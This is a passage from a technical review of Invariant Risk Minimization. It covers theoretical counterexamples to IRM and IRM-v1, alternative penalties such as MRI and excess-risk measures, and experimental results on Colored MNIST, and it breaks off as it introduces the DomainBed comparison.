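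When $f$ is linear, generalization to new environments depends on whether the number of training environments exceeds $d_e$. If it does, every linear predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint with a nonzero classifier does not use the environmental features, apart from degenerate cases. If it does not, and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features, and has lower training risk than the best predictor based on $z_c$ alone. IRM then favors this predictor over the one based on $z_c$ alone, even with infinite data.

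For example, suppose the labels are equally common and every variance is 1. There is one invariant feature, with mean $y$, and two environmental features, with means $y(2, 1)$ in the first environment and $y(1, 2)$ in the second. The sum of the environmental features has mean $3y$ and variance 2 in both environments, so the best classifier on that sum is the same in both. These two environments therefore give no evidence that the sum is unstable. The table compares three predictors in these environments and in a new one where the environmental means reverse to $y(-2, -1)$.

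| Predictor | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Sum of environmental features only | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Both, the exact linear IRM solution | 99.0% | 6.8% |

Ordinary logistic regression on the pooled data also learns the predictor in the last row, so IRM offers no advantage here. A third environment with means $y(3, 1)$ would fix the problem because the sum would have mean $4y$ there, making its best coefficient 4 instead of 3.

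The general construction requires a direction $p$ in which the environmental mean is the same multiple of the variance in every environment, $p \cdot \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu$. The best coefficient on $p \cdot z_e$ is then $2\tilde\mu$ in every environment. This condition gives one equation per environment in $d_e$ unknowns, so a solution exists as long as the environments don't outnumber the unknowns. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor using *only* environmental features can beat the best invariant one, as in the second row, if those features carry a strong enough signal and the labels are reasonably balanced.

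Their threshold is lower than the one in Theorem 9. If the input consists only of $d_c$ invariant and $d_e$ environmental features, and $\Phi$ recovers exactly the invariant ones, Theorem 9 requires more than $d_e + 1 + d_e/d_c$ environments. Either threshold may be hard to meet for images, where the background can vary in thousands of ways and a dataset may have five or ten environments.

### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

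Linear models are well suited to this kind of theory because their behavior in one region determines their behavior everywhere. A flexible model can behave differently in regions where it has no data. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this freedom to build a predictor that looks almost perfectly invariant in training.

In many dimensions, the squared distance between a sample from a Gaussian with variance 1 and the Gaussian's mean is nearly always close to $d_e$. A ball around the mean with radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, for some $\epsilon$ a little above 1, therefore contains almost all the samples. The construction places such a ball around the environmental mean of each class in each training environment. $\Phi$ outputs only the invariant features if $z_e$ falls inside any of the balls, and all the features otherwise. The classifier on top uses the coefficients that ERM would produce.

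On the training data this predictor matches the best invariant predictor except on a fraction of inputs no larger than

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big).$$

For 1,000 environmental features and $\epsilon = 1.5$, that is about 3 inputs in 100 trillion. The gradient penalty shrinks as $p_\epsilon^2$. The predictor does violate the exact constraint, but no realistic dataset would contain an example that reveals the violation.

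In a new environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means, almost every input falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the environmental features now predict the opposite labels strongly enough to outweigh the invariant features, the predictor's error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a small term, which shrinks as the new mean gets farther from the training means. This error bound also assumes that the training environments are similar enough for ERM's coefficients to work reasonably well in each of them.

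Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM "fundamentally does not improve over ERM" in this regime. That conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which proves that a bad predictor with a nearly optimal score exists, but not that training would find it. There is no obvious reason why a neural network would learn a set of balls in a thousand dimensions. Kamath and colleagues add that the example depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them. The theorem does show that the objective alone cannot separate the good predictor from the bad one, so if IRM succeeds on nonlinear problems, the model class, the optimizer or the overlap between environments must be part of the reason.

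### When two environments are enough

Kamath and colleagues describe each possible environment by a parameter $\theta$, such as the share of cows that stand on pasture, and ask when invariance across a few values of $\theta$ implies invariance across all of them.

Assuming that the distribution changes continuously across environments is not enough to guarantee that invariance extends to new ones. In one counterexample, the distribution changes continuously as $\theta$ goes from 0 to 1, but even training on every environment with $\theta$ below ¼ fails to identify the invariant predictors, because the distribution starts to change in a new way after that point.

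Almost any two distinct environments identify every invariance in the family if the set of possible inputs is finite and the probabilities are *analytic* functions of $\theta$, meaning that a power series describes them around each point. An analytic function on a connected region is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. If a representation is not invariant over the whole family, the difference between its conditional averages of $Y$ in two environments is analytic and not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set of environment pairs with measure zero. A finite input set allows only finitely many distinct representations, so the union of these sets also has measure zero.

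The cow example fits this description if we reduce each picture to a few yes-or-no features and let only the pasture share vary. The Gaussian example above, where two environments were not enough, does not contradict the result, because its features are continuous. For infinite input spaces, the theorem requires a set of training environments with positive measure, and hence infinitely many. It requires the same for the scalar version of the constraint behind IRM-v1, even with finite inputs. Kamath and colleagues show with a two-bit example that the scalar version also allows some predictors that the full constraint rules out.

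Even when IRM finds the right invariances, it can choose a predictor that does poorly in new environments. Kamath and colleagues describe a family of environments with two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, in which $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ are both invariant predictors. The first always has a loss of 0.47. The second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between $-1/6$ and $1/3$, because $X_2$ is more often zero when $\theta$ is large. If all the training environments have negative $\theta$, $0.3X_2$ has the lower training loss and IRM picks it. But as $\theta$ approaches $1/3$, its loss approaches 0.5, which is no better than always predicting zero, because $X_2$ becomes uninformative even though its relation to $Y$ stays the same.

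### Why classification depends on overlap

The guarantee for linear regression holds even when inputs move arbitrarily far from the training data. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) prove in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that linear classification has no such guarantee. Their result concerns the *support* of a feature, the set of values it can take.

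Suppose the label depends on which side of a plane the invariant features fall, and the training data leave a gap around that plane. Many slightly tilted planes then separate the training data equally well but disagree on points farther out, so no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the right answer in every new environment. A guarantee therefore requires that the invariant features take only values that occurred in training, although the frequencies of those values may change.

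For spurious features, the need for overlap depends on how much they add. Ahuja and colleagues call the invariant features *fully informative* if the rest of the input reveals nothing more about the label. This is the usual case when people label clear photographs, because the shape of the cow settles the answer and the pasture adds nothing. Consider a label equal to an invariant bit $x_{\text{inv}}$, and a spurious bit $x_{\text{spu}}$ that usually agrees with it. The classifier

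$$\text{predict 1 if } x_{\text{inv}} + 0.5\,x_{\text{spu}} > 0.75$$

makes no errors on any combination of bits. It is optimal in every environment of this kind, so it satisfies IRM's constraint for classification error, and adding more environments would not remove it. If a new environment sets $x_{\text{spu}}$ to 10, it predicts 1 regardless of the invariant bit.

With fully informative features, ERM and IRM succeed or fail together. Both solve the problem if every combination of invariant and spurious features in the new environments also occurred in training, and both fail if the spurious features can take new values. This is a problem for IRM because the cows and camels example that motivated it has fully informative features.

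Ahuja and colleagues propose adding an *information bottleneck*, a preference for representations with low entropy, meaning that they carry little information. In the two-bit case, a representation that keeps both bits has higher entropy than one that keeps only the invariant bit, so the bottleneck discards the spurious bit. They prove that, if the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus noise, this works even when the spurious features later take new values. The bottleneck alone fails when the spurious feature is both simpler and more predictive than the invariant ones, and in that case the invariance constraint excludes it. Their combined method adds a penalty on the variance of the model's output to IRM-v1.

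IRM's advantage over ERM in this theory comes from partially informative invariant features, such as $X_1$ in Example 1, which lacks some of the information about $Y$ that $X_2$ contains. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*. If the average of $Y$ given the whole input is the same in every environment and each environment covers all possible inputs, ERM and IRM reach the same solution with about the same amount of data. If hidden common causes or effects of $Y$ make that average change across environments, ERM stays biased however much data it gets, but IRM can approach the stable predictor.

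### How much data, and from how many environments?

Requiring exact invariance in finite samples can rule out every useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues took three environments that share a useful invariant predictor and changed their probabilities by at most 0.005, roughly as sampling noise would. Only the zero predictor then satisfied the scalar constraint exactly. A finite penalty weight tolerates such noise, and Ahuja and colleagues also allow some error by letting the squared gradient be as large as a small number $\epsilon$. For linear models, they prove that the solution then lies within about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the stable coefficients, given a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving this distance takes 16 times as much data.

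The result extends to polynomials of degree $p$, but the number of environments must then grow as $n^p$ for $n$ inputs. With 100 inputs and degree 2, that is on the order of 10,000 environments. This nonlinear guarantee is compatible with Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction using balls, because a polynomial that ignores a feature throughout a ball must ignore it everywhere.

Other theory replaces worst-case guarantees with probabilistic ones by assuming that environments are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (2022) proves that, for linear systems of $n$ variables, approximate invariance carries over to a new environment with probability $1 - \delta$ if the number of training environments is proportional to $n^4/\delta$. Ignoring the constant factor, this bound is 200,000 environments for ten variables and a 5% chance of failure,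 though the paper gives smaller bounds for restricted interventions.

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, 2025) assumes, instead of invariance, that some predictor has reasonably low error in every environment of a family. It characterizes how many random environments a learner needs to find a predictor that does nearly as well. This number is finite for every class of predictors that is learnable in the ordinary sense. The result suggests that collecting many representative environments can serve much of the purpose of the invariance constraint, though it does not fix the problems with IRM itself.

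Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, gives a formula for the number of samples per environment under ordinary training. The proof assumes that one predictor trained on the pooled data fits the environments at least as well as separate predictors trained on each, but the opposite is true. If two environments have opposite labels, for example, no single predictor can fit both, but separate predictors can.

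### What a practitioner would have to believe

Recent work has clarified what kind of variety the environments must have, though these limits remain. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) studies subsets of variables instead of learned representations and uses ICP's stricter notion of invariance. Under two conditions, the invariant subsets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of $Y$ and none of its direct or indirect effects. The first is that the environments disturb the relation between $Y$ and its effects in a way that makes any subset containing an effect fail invariance. The second is that they disturb the direct causes in a way that makes any subset missing one fail invariance. Either condition can hold without the other, so it is too vague to require only "diverse environments".

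Someone who relies on IRM to handle new environments would have to believe roughly the following:

- Some learnable features have the same average relation to the target in the training environments and in the future ones. New labelling rules or a new definition of the target would break this.
- The spurious relations change between the training environments, and by more than sampling noise. If every country photographs its cows on pasture, pasture looks invariant.
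- There are enough environments for the number of ways in which spurious features can vary. *Doubly robust identification of treatment effects from multiple environments* (2025) notes that two can be enough, but that the number must grow with the number of variables if each environment intervenes on just one. Splitting the data more finely is not a free remedy. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) recommends merging similar conditions when each has few samples, at the cost of letting more false invariances through.
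- No coincidence hides a bad predictor. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) has to assume that spurious variables never exactly compensate for a missing stable one, and the sum of features in the Gaussian example shows how easily they can cancel when environments are few.
- New inputs stay within the range of the training data, or the model has the right form to extrapolate beyond it. In classification, even a correct linear form may not be enough.
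- The spurious relation will weaken enough to justify giving it up. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyzes ordinary training with a stable feature that is right 77.5% of the time and a shortcut that is right 90% of the time in training. The trained model follows the shortcut. In a new environment where the shortcut is right 85% of the time, this is still the better choice, and in one where it is right 35% of the time, it is much worse than chance.

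Training data can give some evidence about the second and third of these beliefs, but testing for invariance is difficult. In Patel's experiments, two natural tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% wrongly rejected invariant subsets 49.3% and 100% of the time. The first and last beliefs are about future environments, so they have to come from knowledge of the problem.

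## Can a predictor satisfy the IRM-v1 penalty without being invariant?

It can, and adding more environments doesn't always help. The original IRM constraint requires the average of $Y$ to agree across environments at every feature value. IRM-v1 replaces this with one equation per environment. For squared loss and a predictor $f$, the penalty is zero when

$$\mathbb{E}^e\big[f(X)\,(f(X) - Y)\big] = 0, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \mathbb{E}^e[f^2] = \mathbb{E}^e[fY].$$

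An invariant predictor has zero penalty because its errors average to zero at each output value. A predictor that isn't invariant can also have zero penalty, because errors at different output values can cancel. For example, it can be overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. Kamath and colleagues found a simple problem in which such a predictor's errors cancel in every environment.

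### A counterexample with two bits

The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ are unreliable copies of it. $X_1$ disagrees with $Y$ 10% of the time in every environment. $X_2$ disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. In the cow problem, $X_1$ would be the animal's shape and $X_2$ the pasture.

Only the zero predictor and $0.8\,X_1$ satisfy the full constraint in both environments. The coefficient is 0.8 because $Y$ averages $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ when $X_1 = 1$. The IRM solution is $0.8\,X_1$ because it has the lower risk.

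For IRM-v1, let $f = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$. The average of $X_1Y$ is 0.8 in both environments, and the average of $X_2Y$ is 0.6 in one and 0.5 in the other. The average of $X_1X_2$ is the product of the two, 0.48 or 0.40. The two zero-penalty equations are therefore

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 0.96\,w_1w_2 = 0.8\,w_1 + 0.6\,w_2,$$
$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 0.80\,w_1w_2 = 0.8\,w_1 + 0.5\,w_2.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $0.16\,w_1w_2 = 0.1\,w_2$. In Example 1, the same step forced the weight on the spurious input to be zero. Here it allows either $w_2 = 0$ or $w_1 = 0.625$. With $w_1 = 0.625$, either equation gives $w_2 = \pm 0.331$.

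The positive root gives a predictor that outputs $0.9557\,X_1$ when the bits agree and $0.2943\,X_1$ when they differ. Its total training loss is lower than that of $0.8\,X_1$, so IRM-v1 selects it when the penalty must be exactly zero. The table shows its averages in the two training environments and in a new one where $X_2$ disagrees with $Y$ 90% of the time.

| Average | $X_2$ wrong 20% | $X_2$ wrong 25% | $X_2$ wrong 90% (new) |
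|---|---|---|---|
| $f^2$ | 0.698 | 0.665 | 0.235 |
| $fY$ | 0.698 | 0.665 | 0.235 |
| $Y$ when $f = 0.9557$ | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0 |
| $Y$ when $f = 0.2943$ | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.976 |

The top two rows match in every column, so the penalty is zero even in the new environment. The bottom two rows change from column to column, so the predictor is not invariant. In the first environment, its output is 0.010 too large in magnitude on the 74% of inputs where the bits agree, and 0.090 too small on the other 26%. The penalty weights each error by the size of the output, so the two groups contribute $+0.0069$ and $-0.0069$, which cancel.

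Kamath and colleagues compare the predictors by half the squared error:

| Predictor | $X_2$ wrong 20% | $X_2$ wrong 25% | $X_2$ wrong 90% (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $0.8\,X_1$ (true IRM) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRM-v1 with zero penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Their paper reports a loss of 0.28 for ERM in the new environment, but the ERM predictor it lists has a loss of 0.30. With either figure, IRM-v1 has a slightly higher training loss than ERM and also does worse in the new environment.

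More environments of this kind would not rule out the false solution. The derivative in the penalty is a linear function of how often $X_2$ is wrong, so if it is zero at two error rates, it is zero at all of them. Additional environments can only change which of the remaining predictors has the lowest training loss, and the false solution has the lowest as long as the average error rate of $X_2$ is below about 29%. A heavier penalty doesn't help either, because the weight on $X_2$ rises from 0.25 under ERM to 0.33 as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

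Léon Bottou, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, worked out when such solutions exist. If $X_1$ is wrong with probability $\alpha$, they require $(1 - 2\alpha)^2 > \tfrac12$, so $\alpha$ must be below 0.146 or above 0.854. In the 2019 paper's image benchmark, $X_1$ corresponds to the digit, $X_2$ to its color, and $\alpha$ is 0.25. At that value the false solutions don't exist, and an exact solution of IRM-v1 is the right predictor. Its loss stays at 0.375 when the color is wrong 90% of the time, compared with 0.985 for ERM. Success on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that IRM-v1 will work on problems with cleaner labels. Kamath and colleagues found the same failure for logistic loss when $\alpha$ is below 0.077.

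Every nonzero predictor in the table has the same sign as $X_1$, so each classifies 90% of inputs correctly in every environment. Bottou's formula implies that the signs also match for all squared-loss solutions in this family with positive $w_1$, because $w_1$ is always larger in magnitude than $w_2$ unless $X_1$ is perfect. The false solution has the wrong confidence, which matters if its probabilities need to be reliable but doesn't affect its classification accuracy.

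Kamath and colleagues tested whether trained neural networks fail as they do in the counterexample, using squared loss and colored digits with the counterexample's error rates. Over 100 random choices of hyperparameters, IRM-v1 and ERM had about the same loss in the new environment, although the theory predicts that IRM-v1 does worse. The gap was clearer in a network that processed the digit and the color separately, especially when the color was the stable feature. It was generally harder to see with logistic loss. The counterexample shows a defect in the objective, but ordinary training may not reach the bad optimum.

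### Sampling noise and the limits of exact invariance

Small changes in the probabilities can leave only the zero predictor with exactly zero penalty. In the last section's experiment showing this, $X_1$ was wrong 25% of the time in three environments, and the largest change was about one standard error for 7,500 examples per environment.

The best coefficient on $X_1$ is one minus twice its error rate. Before the change, this coefficient was 0.5 in all three environments. Afterwards it was 0.510, 0.490 and 0.498, so no single coefficient is best in all three.

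With a finite $\lambda$, a useful predictor can have a lower IRM-v1 objective than the zero predictor even if its penalty is not exactly zero. The predictor $0.5\,X_1$ has a total loss about 0.37 lower than the zero predictor and a total squared gradient of about 0.00005. Among multiples of $X_1$, it therefore has a lower objective than those near zero until $\lambda$ reaches about 7,400, after which the best multiple is very close to zero. Kamath and colleagues saw this kind of jump when they solved the full problem. For small $\lambda$, the noisy environments gave similar results to the exact ones, but as $\lambda$ grew, they abruptly gave the zero predictor.

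This limits how large $\lambda$ can be. Since the penalty on the useful predictor comes from squared sampling errors, the limit should rise roughly in proportion to the amount of data. Kamath and colleagues suggest relaxing the original constraint instead, so that the risk of $w$ need only be within some $\varepsilon$ of the best risk in each environment. They leave open how to implement this.

Even a perfect version of the IRM constraint can allow a predictor whose loss later rises. In the earlier example, $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ were both invariant, and IRM chose $0.3X_2$, whose loss later rose to that of the zero predictor. Requiring the whole distribution of $Y$ given the features to be invariant, not only its average, doesn't exclude this choice, because $X_2$ meets that requirement too. Requiring the joint distribution of $Y$ and the features to stay fixed would exclude it, since the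 loss could then not vary. But no representation can meet that requirement if the share of cows differs between countries. The right requirement depends on what one knows about future environments, so a better penalty cannot determine it.

### Conditioning on the label instead

The most direct way to fix the two-bit failure is to test more than one average. In that example, weighting the errors by $f^3$ instead of $f$ gives averages of 0.006 and 0.015 in the two training environments, so a penalty that included both weightings would reject the false solution. A predictor with many output values may need many such tests, and each one adds sampling noise. Kamath and colleagues call for practical methods that use a nonlinear $w$, which amounts to testing more averages.

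*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* argues that the problem is how IRM compares environments. The full constraint compares them only indirectly, by requiring the average of $Y$ at each output to equal the same fixed function of that output in every environment. For squared loss, IRM-v1 instead requires $\mathbb{E}^e[fY] = \mathbb{E}^e[f^2]$, where the right side is an average that can change between environments. In the two-bit example, both sides equal 0.698 in one environment and 0.665 in the other.

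The paper's alternative, MRI (for "mirror reflected IRM"), reverses the conditioning by requiring the average *output* given the label, $\mathbb{E}^e[f(X) \mid Y = y]$, to be the same in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that $\mathbb{E}^e[f(X)\,Y]$ be the same.

For a linear model this constraint is linear in the weights, so with a convex loss every local optimum is global. In the two-bit example, the constraint is $0.8\,w_1 + 0.6\,w_2 = 0.8\,w_1 + 0.5\,w_2$, which forces $w_2 = 0$. Minimizing the risk then gives $0.8\,X_1$. The paper proves that MRI-v1 removes every spurious feature from a linear predictor if there are more environments than spurious features and the environments differ in enough directions. On image problems, it reports results close to the best possible and much better than IRM-v1's.

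These results assume that the distribution of $Y$ is the same in every environment. Example 1, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, violates this assumption, and the method fails there. The average of $fY$ for $f = aX_1 + bX_2$ is $s(a + 2b)$, which is the same for $s = 10$ and $s = 20$ only if $a + 2b = 0$. The stable rule $\hat Y = X_1$ does not satisfy this condition, and the best predictor that does is $f = 0$.

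The full MRI condition has the opposite problem on Example 1, where every linear rule satisfies it, including ERM's. This is because, in both environments, the average of $X_1$ given $Y$ is $Y/2$ and the average of $X_2$ given $Y$ is $Y$. MRI therefore better suits problems in which the label generates the features and the label's distribution stays fixed, and it can't simply replace IRM-v1 elsewhere.

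### Measuring the violation in units of risk

Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, trace a different weakness to the scale of the features. For squared error, let $G_e = \mathbb{E}^e[\Phi\Phi^\top]$ be the matrix of average products of features, known as the *Gram matrix*, and let $w_e$ be the best classifier in environment $e$. The 2019 paper rejected the squared distance $\lVert w - w_e\rVert^2$ and adopted $\lVert G_e(w - w_e)\rVert^2$, the normal-equation penalty. Khezeli and colleagues propose a penalty between the two:

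$$\big\lVert G_e^{1/2}(w - w_e)\big\rVert^2 = R^e(w \circ \Phi) - R^e(w_e \circ \Phi).$$

This is the *excess risk*, the amount by which the best classifier on the same features would lower the squared error. They show that the normal-equation penalty is at least the excess risk times the smallest eigenvalue of $G_e$ and at most the excess risk times the largest. If some combination of features is nearly always close to zero, the smallest eigenvalue is very small, and the penalty can be very small even when the classifier is far from optimal.

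With a single feature $f$, $G_e$ is $\mathbb{E}^e[f^2]$, and the excess risk is the normal-equation penalty divided by $G_e$. This division fixes the problem with units, because measuring everything in units ten times smaller multiplies both the risk and the excess risk by 100. The same $\lambda$ therefore still works.

However, dividing zero by a positive number still gives zero, so the false two-bit solution passes. Larger representations don't rule it out, because a representation can always use that solution as its only feature. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction with balls, the environmental features are active on such a small fraction of the training inputs that even the excess risk would be far too small to notice.

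The new penalty can also be hard to optimize. In Example 1 with features $X_1$ and $cX_2$ and classifier $(1, 0)$, the excess risk is $s^2/(1+s)$ whenever $c$ is not zero. For $s = 10$, it is 9.1 at both $c = 1$ and $c = 0.001$, then drops to zero at $c = 0$. Unlike the squared distance, it does not grow without limit as $c$ approaches the right answer, zero. But because it is constant for nonzero $c$, gradient descent on this penalty does not reduce $c$.

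Khezeli and colleagues tested a method based on this penalty, IRMv2, and a version of IRM-v1 that adapts $\lambda$ to the smallest eigenvalue. The results were mixed:

- On a synthetic version of the cow problem, IRMv2 had error rates of 45%, 35% and 23% in three environments, against 47%, 52% and 47% for IRM-v1. But a reference model trained on data without the spurious correlation had 42%, 50% and 42%, which is surprisingly poor and makes the result hard to interpret.
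- On another synthetic classification problem, IRM-v1 had an error rate of 22% and IRMv2 about 48%, close to guessing.
- On four image datasets, with models chosen by their accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, the average accuracies were 77.0% for ERM, 76.8% for IRMv2, 75.4% for IRM-v1 and 68.4% for the adaptive version. The low figure comes mainly from unstable training on one dataset.

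### The total-variation reading

*Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) connects the penalty to image processing. The *total variation* of a function is the total amount it changes across its domain, and engineers minimize it to remove noise from images. If the classifier $w$ varies with the environment, IRM-v1's penalty becomes the average squared gradient of the risk with respect to $w$. In image processing, squared-gradient penalties tend to blur sharp edges, whereas absolute-gradient penalties preserve them and favor functions that are flat with occasional jumps.

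Lai and Wang therefore replace the average of the squared gradients with the square of the average absolute gradient. They hope this will make the risk flat across environments. If the derivatives in two environments are 1 and 0, the old penalty is 0.5 and the new one is 0.25, so a violation concentrated in one environment is penalized less.

Both penalties are zero only when the gradient is zero in every environment, as it is for the false two-bit solution. The change therefore affects how training weighs one violation against another, but not which predictors count as invariant.

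The theory also makes strong assumptions, including that the environment affects the risk only through $w$, not through $\Phi$, which comes close to assuming that $\Phi$ is already invariant. Lai and Wang prove that the new objective can match the worst-case risk if $\lambda$ may depend on $\Phi$. But the required $\lambda$ makes up the difference between the average and the worst-case risk, so calculating it requires knowing the worst case. They also show that the training environments must cover the future ones in a precise sense.

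The experiments mostly show small gains. On synthetic data with known environments, the new penalty raised average accuracy by 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points over IRM-v1, generally less than the spread between runs. It raised accuracy on income prediction from 82.3% to 83.3%, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, while ERM reached 82.2%. On house prices it cut the test error from 0.82 to 0.44, the same as ERM's. A variant that infers the environments from other variables reduced that error to 0.34.

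### Penalizing environments that were never observed

Yoshida and Slavakis found that a low training risk can make the IRM-v1 penalty small whatever features the model uses. To address this, they want to penalize the model in more varied environments without collecting more data. This is easy to do by combining the risks of existing environments, because risk is linear in the data distribution. In the two-bit problem, $X_2$ is wrong 25% of the time in one environment and 20% of the time in another. Weighting their risks by 2 and $-1$ and adding them gives the exact risk of an environment where $X_2$ is wrong 30% of the time.

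IRM-v1's penalty is not linear in this way, because it averages the gradient first and squares it afterwards. Yoshida and Slavakis reverse the order, squaring each example's gradient and then averaging:

$$J_e(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}^e\Big[\big|\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\,\ell(w\,\Phi(X),\, Y)\big|^2\Big].$$

This is never smaller than the original penalty. One version then takes the largest weighted sum of the $J_e$, where the weights add up to 1 and each is at least a chosen minimum, which may be negative. Another version adds the variance of the $J_e$ across environments to their sum.

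Squaring the gradients before averaging them causes a problem when labels are noisy. For half the squared error, each example's gradient is $f(f - Y)$, so $J_e$ is zero only if every prediction is either zero or exactly right. In the two-bit problem, the true invariant predictor has $J_e = 0.23$ in both training environments, while the false solution has 0.09 and 0.11. The new penalty therefore favors the false solution unless the smallest allowed extrapolation weight is below about $-6.5$, which corresponds to an environment where $X_2$ is wrong 58% of the time.

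Yoshida and Slavakis report that their method consistently outperformed other versions of IRM in both accuracy and calibration on synthetic data and four image datasets, and that it improved some of those versions when combined with them. They target large networks that fit the training data closely, where the difficulty with noisy labels may matter less.

### Why the penalty shrinks a shortcut but does not remove it

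*From Objectives to What Models Learn* offers a diagnosis rather than a new penalty. It uses Landau theory, in which physicists expand a material's energy in powers of a small magnetization to predict when the material becomes magnetic. Here the small quantity is the weight $\beta$ that a model puts on a shortcut. In the simplest case, $\beta = w\theta$ is the product of two trained parameters, as in a two-layer linear network, both with weight decay $\mu$.

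The terms of second order in $w$ and $\theta$ determine whether a small shortcut weight grows or dies out. The fourth-order terms affect how large it becomes once it has started to grow. IRM-v1's penalty for one feature is

$$\lambda\,\beta^2\;\overline{(c_e - q_e\,\beta)^2},$$

where the bar denotes an average over environments, and $c_e$ and $q_e$ are again the averages of the feature times $Y$ and of the feature squared. For small $\beta$, this is close to $\lambda\,\overline{c_e^2}\,\beta^2$. Since $\beta$ is itself a product, that term is already of fourth order. IRM-v1 therefore cannot stop a shortcut from starting to grow, and at any finite $\lambda$ it only makes the final weight smaller.

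The paper solves a simplified model exactly. Let $c$ be the shortcut's average product with $Y$, $q$ its average square, and $\gamma$ its sensitivity to the environment. With a second-order penalty of strength $\lambda_2$ and a fourth-order penalty of strength $\lambda_4$, the final weight is

$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\big(|c| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)},\ 0\big)}{q + \lambda_4\gamma}.$$

For $c = 0.5$, $q = 2.25$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$, the shortcut has a weight of 0.133 without a penalty. A fourth-order penalty reduces the weight to 0.024 at $\lambda_4 = 10$ and 0.003 at $\lambda_4 = 100$, but never to zero. A second-order penalty reduces it to zero at $\lambda_2 = 1.05$. A penalty that matches feature averages across environments, for example, has a second-order term if those averages differ.

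The expansion also helps explain the abrupt collapse to zero. Its leading coefficient is the average of $c_e^2$ rather than the variation of $c_e$ between environments, so near $\beta = 0$ the penalty shrinks the weights on stable features too. For a stable feature whose best weight is $\beta_0$, the penalty is $\lambda c^2\beta^2(1 - \beta/\beta_0)^2$. This is zero at both 0 and $\beta_0$ but has a maximum between them that grows with $\lambda$, so a model that starts near zero under a heavy penalty may never get past it.

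In experiments with small linear and nonlinear networks, the shortcut's weight under IRM-v1 did not fall steadily as $\lambda$ increased, as the theory predicts. In one experiment, the networks classified handwritten digits, with a bright corner marker as the shortcut. It took a lower strength of IRM-v1 than of several other methods to damage what the networks had learned about the digits.

The theory is most accurate when the shortcut's weight is already small, and the paper tests it only on small models. The paper also doesn't provide a second-order penalty that is safe for general use. The penalties that best preserved stable features used each feature's true sensitivity to the environment, which a finite set of training environments cannot determine without further assumptions.

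## Does IRM-v1 beat ordinary training in supervised experiments?

IRM-v1 clearly beats ERM on datasets built so that a shortcut predicts the training labels better than the real signal does but reverses in the test data. On ordinary image benchmarks the two methods score about the same, with ERM often slightly ahead. The reported rankings depend heavily on how researchers choose $\lambda$.

### Colored MNIST

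The best-known test comes from the 2019 paper. Colored MNIST adds a color shortcut to a standard set of handwritten digits:

1. Label the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other.
2. Flip 25% of the labels at random.
3. Color each digit red or green to match its label after flipping, but use the wrong color for a fixed share of images. This share is 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

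Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, ran the benchmark with the 2019 paper's settings. The grayscale oracle is a network whose input images have no color.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM-v1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Grayscale oracle | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

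A rule that uses only color would be right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test, and ERM's accuracies are close to these. IRM-v1's training accuracy is 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy is within about six points of the oracle's.

The benchmark favors IRM in several ways. The label noise matters most, because it limits shape to 75% accuracy and makes color the better predictor in training. With clean labels, shape would predict nearly every label correctly, and ERM would gain much less from using color. Color is also the only shortcut, and its reliability differs between the two training environments, so two environments are enough to reveal it. And at a noise rate of 25%, the false solutions from the two-bit problem don't exist.

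The test environment is extreme as well. For a fixed predictor, accuracy changes linearly with the share of miscolored images, so we can estimate from the table that the two methods break even when roughly 34% of images are miscolored. At 25%, which is already more than in either training environment, ERM would still win by about 78% to 70%. Krueger and colleagues also note that some of their scores come from tuning on the test set, which a practitioner could not do.

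### DomainBed and the problem of choosing settings

In 2020, two of the four people who wrote the IRM paper published a much less favorable comparison. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that inconsistent tuning explained many of the gains that earlier papers had credited to new algorithms. Their testbed, DomainBed, compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets:

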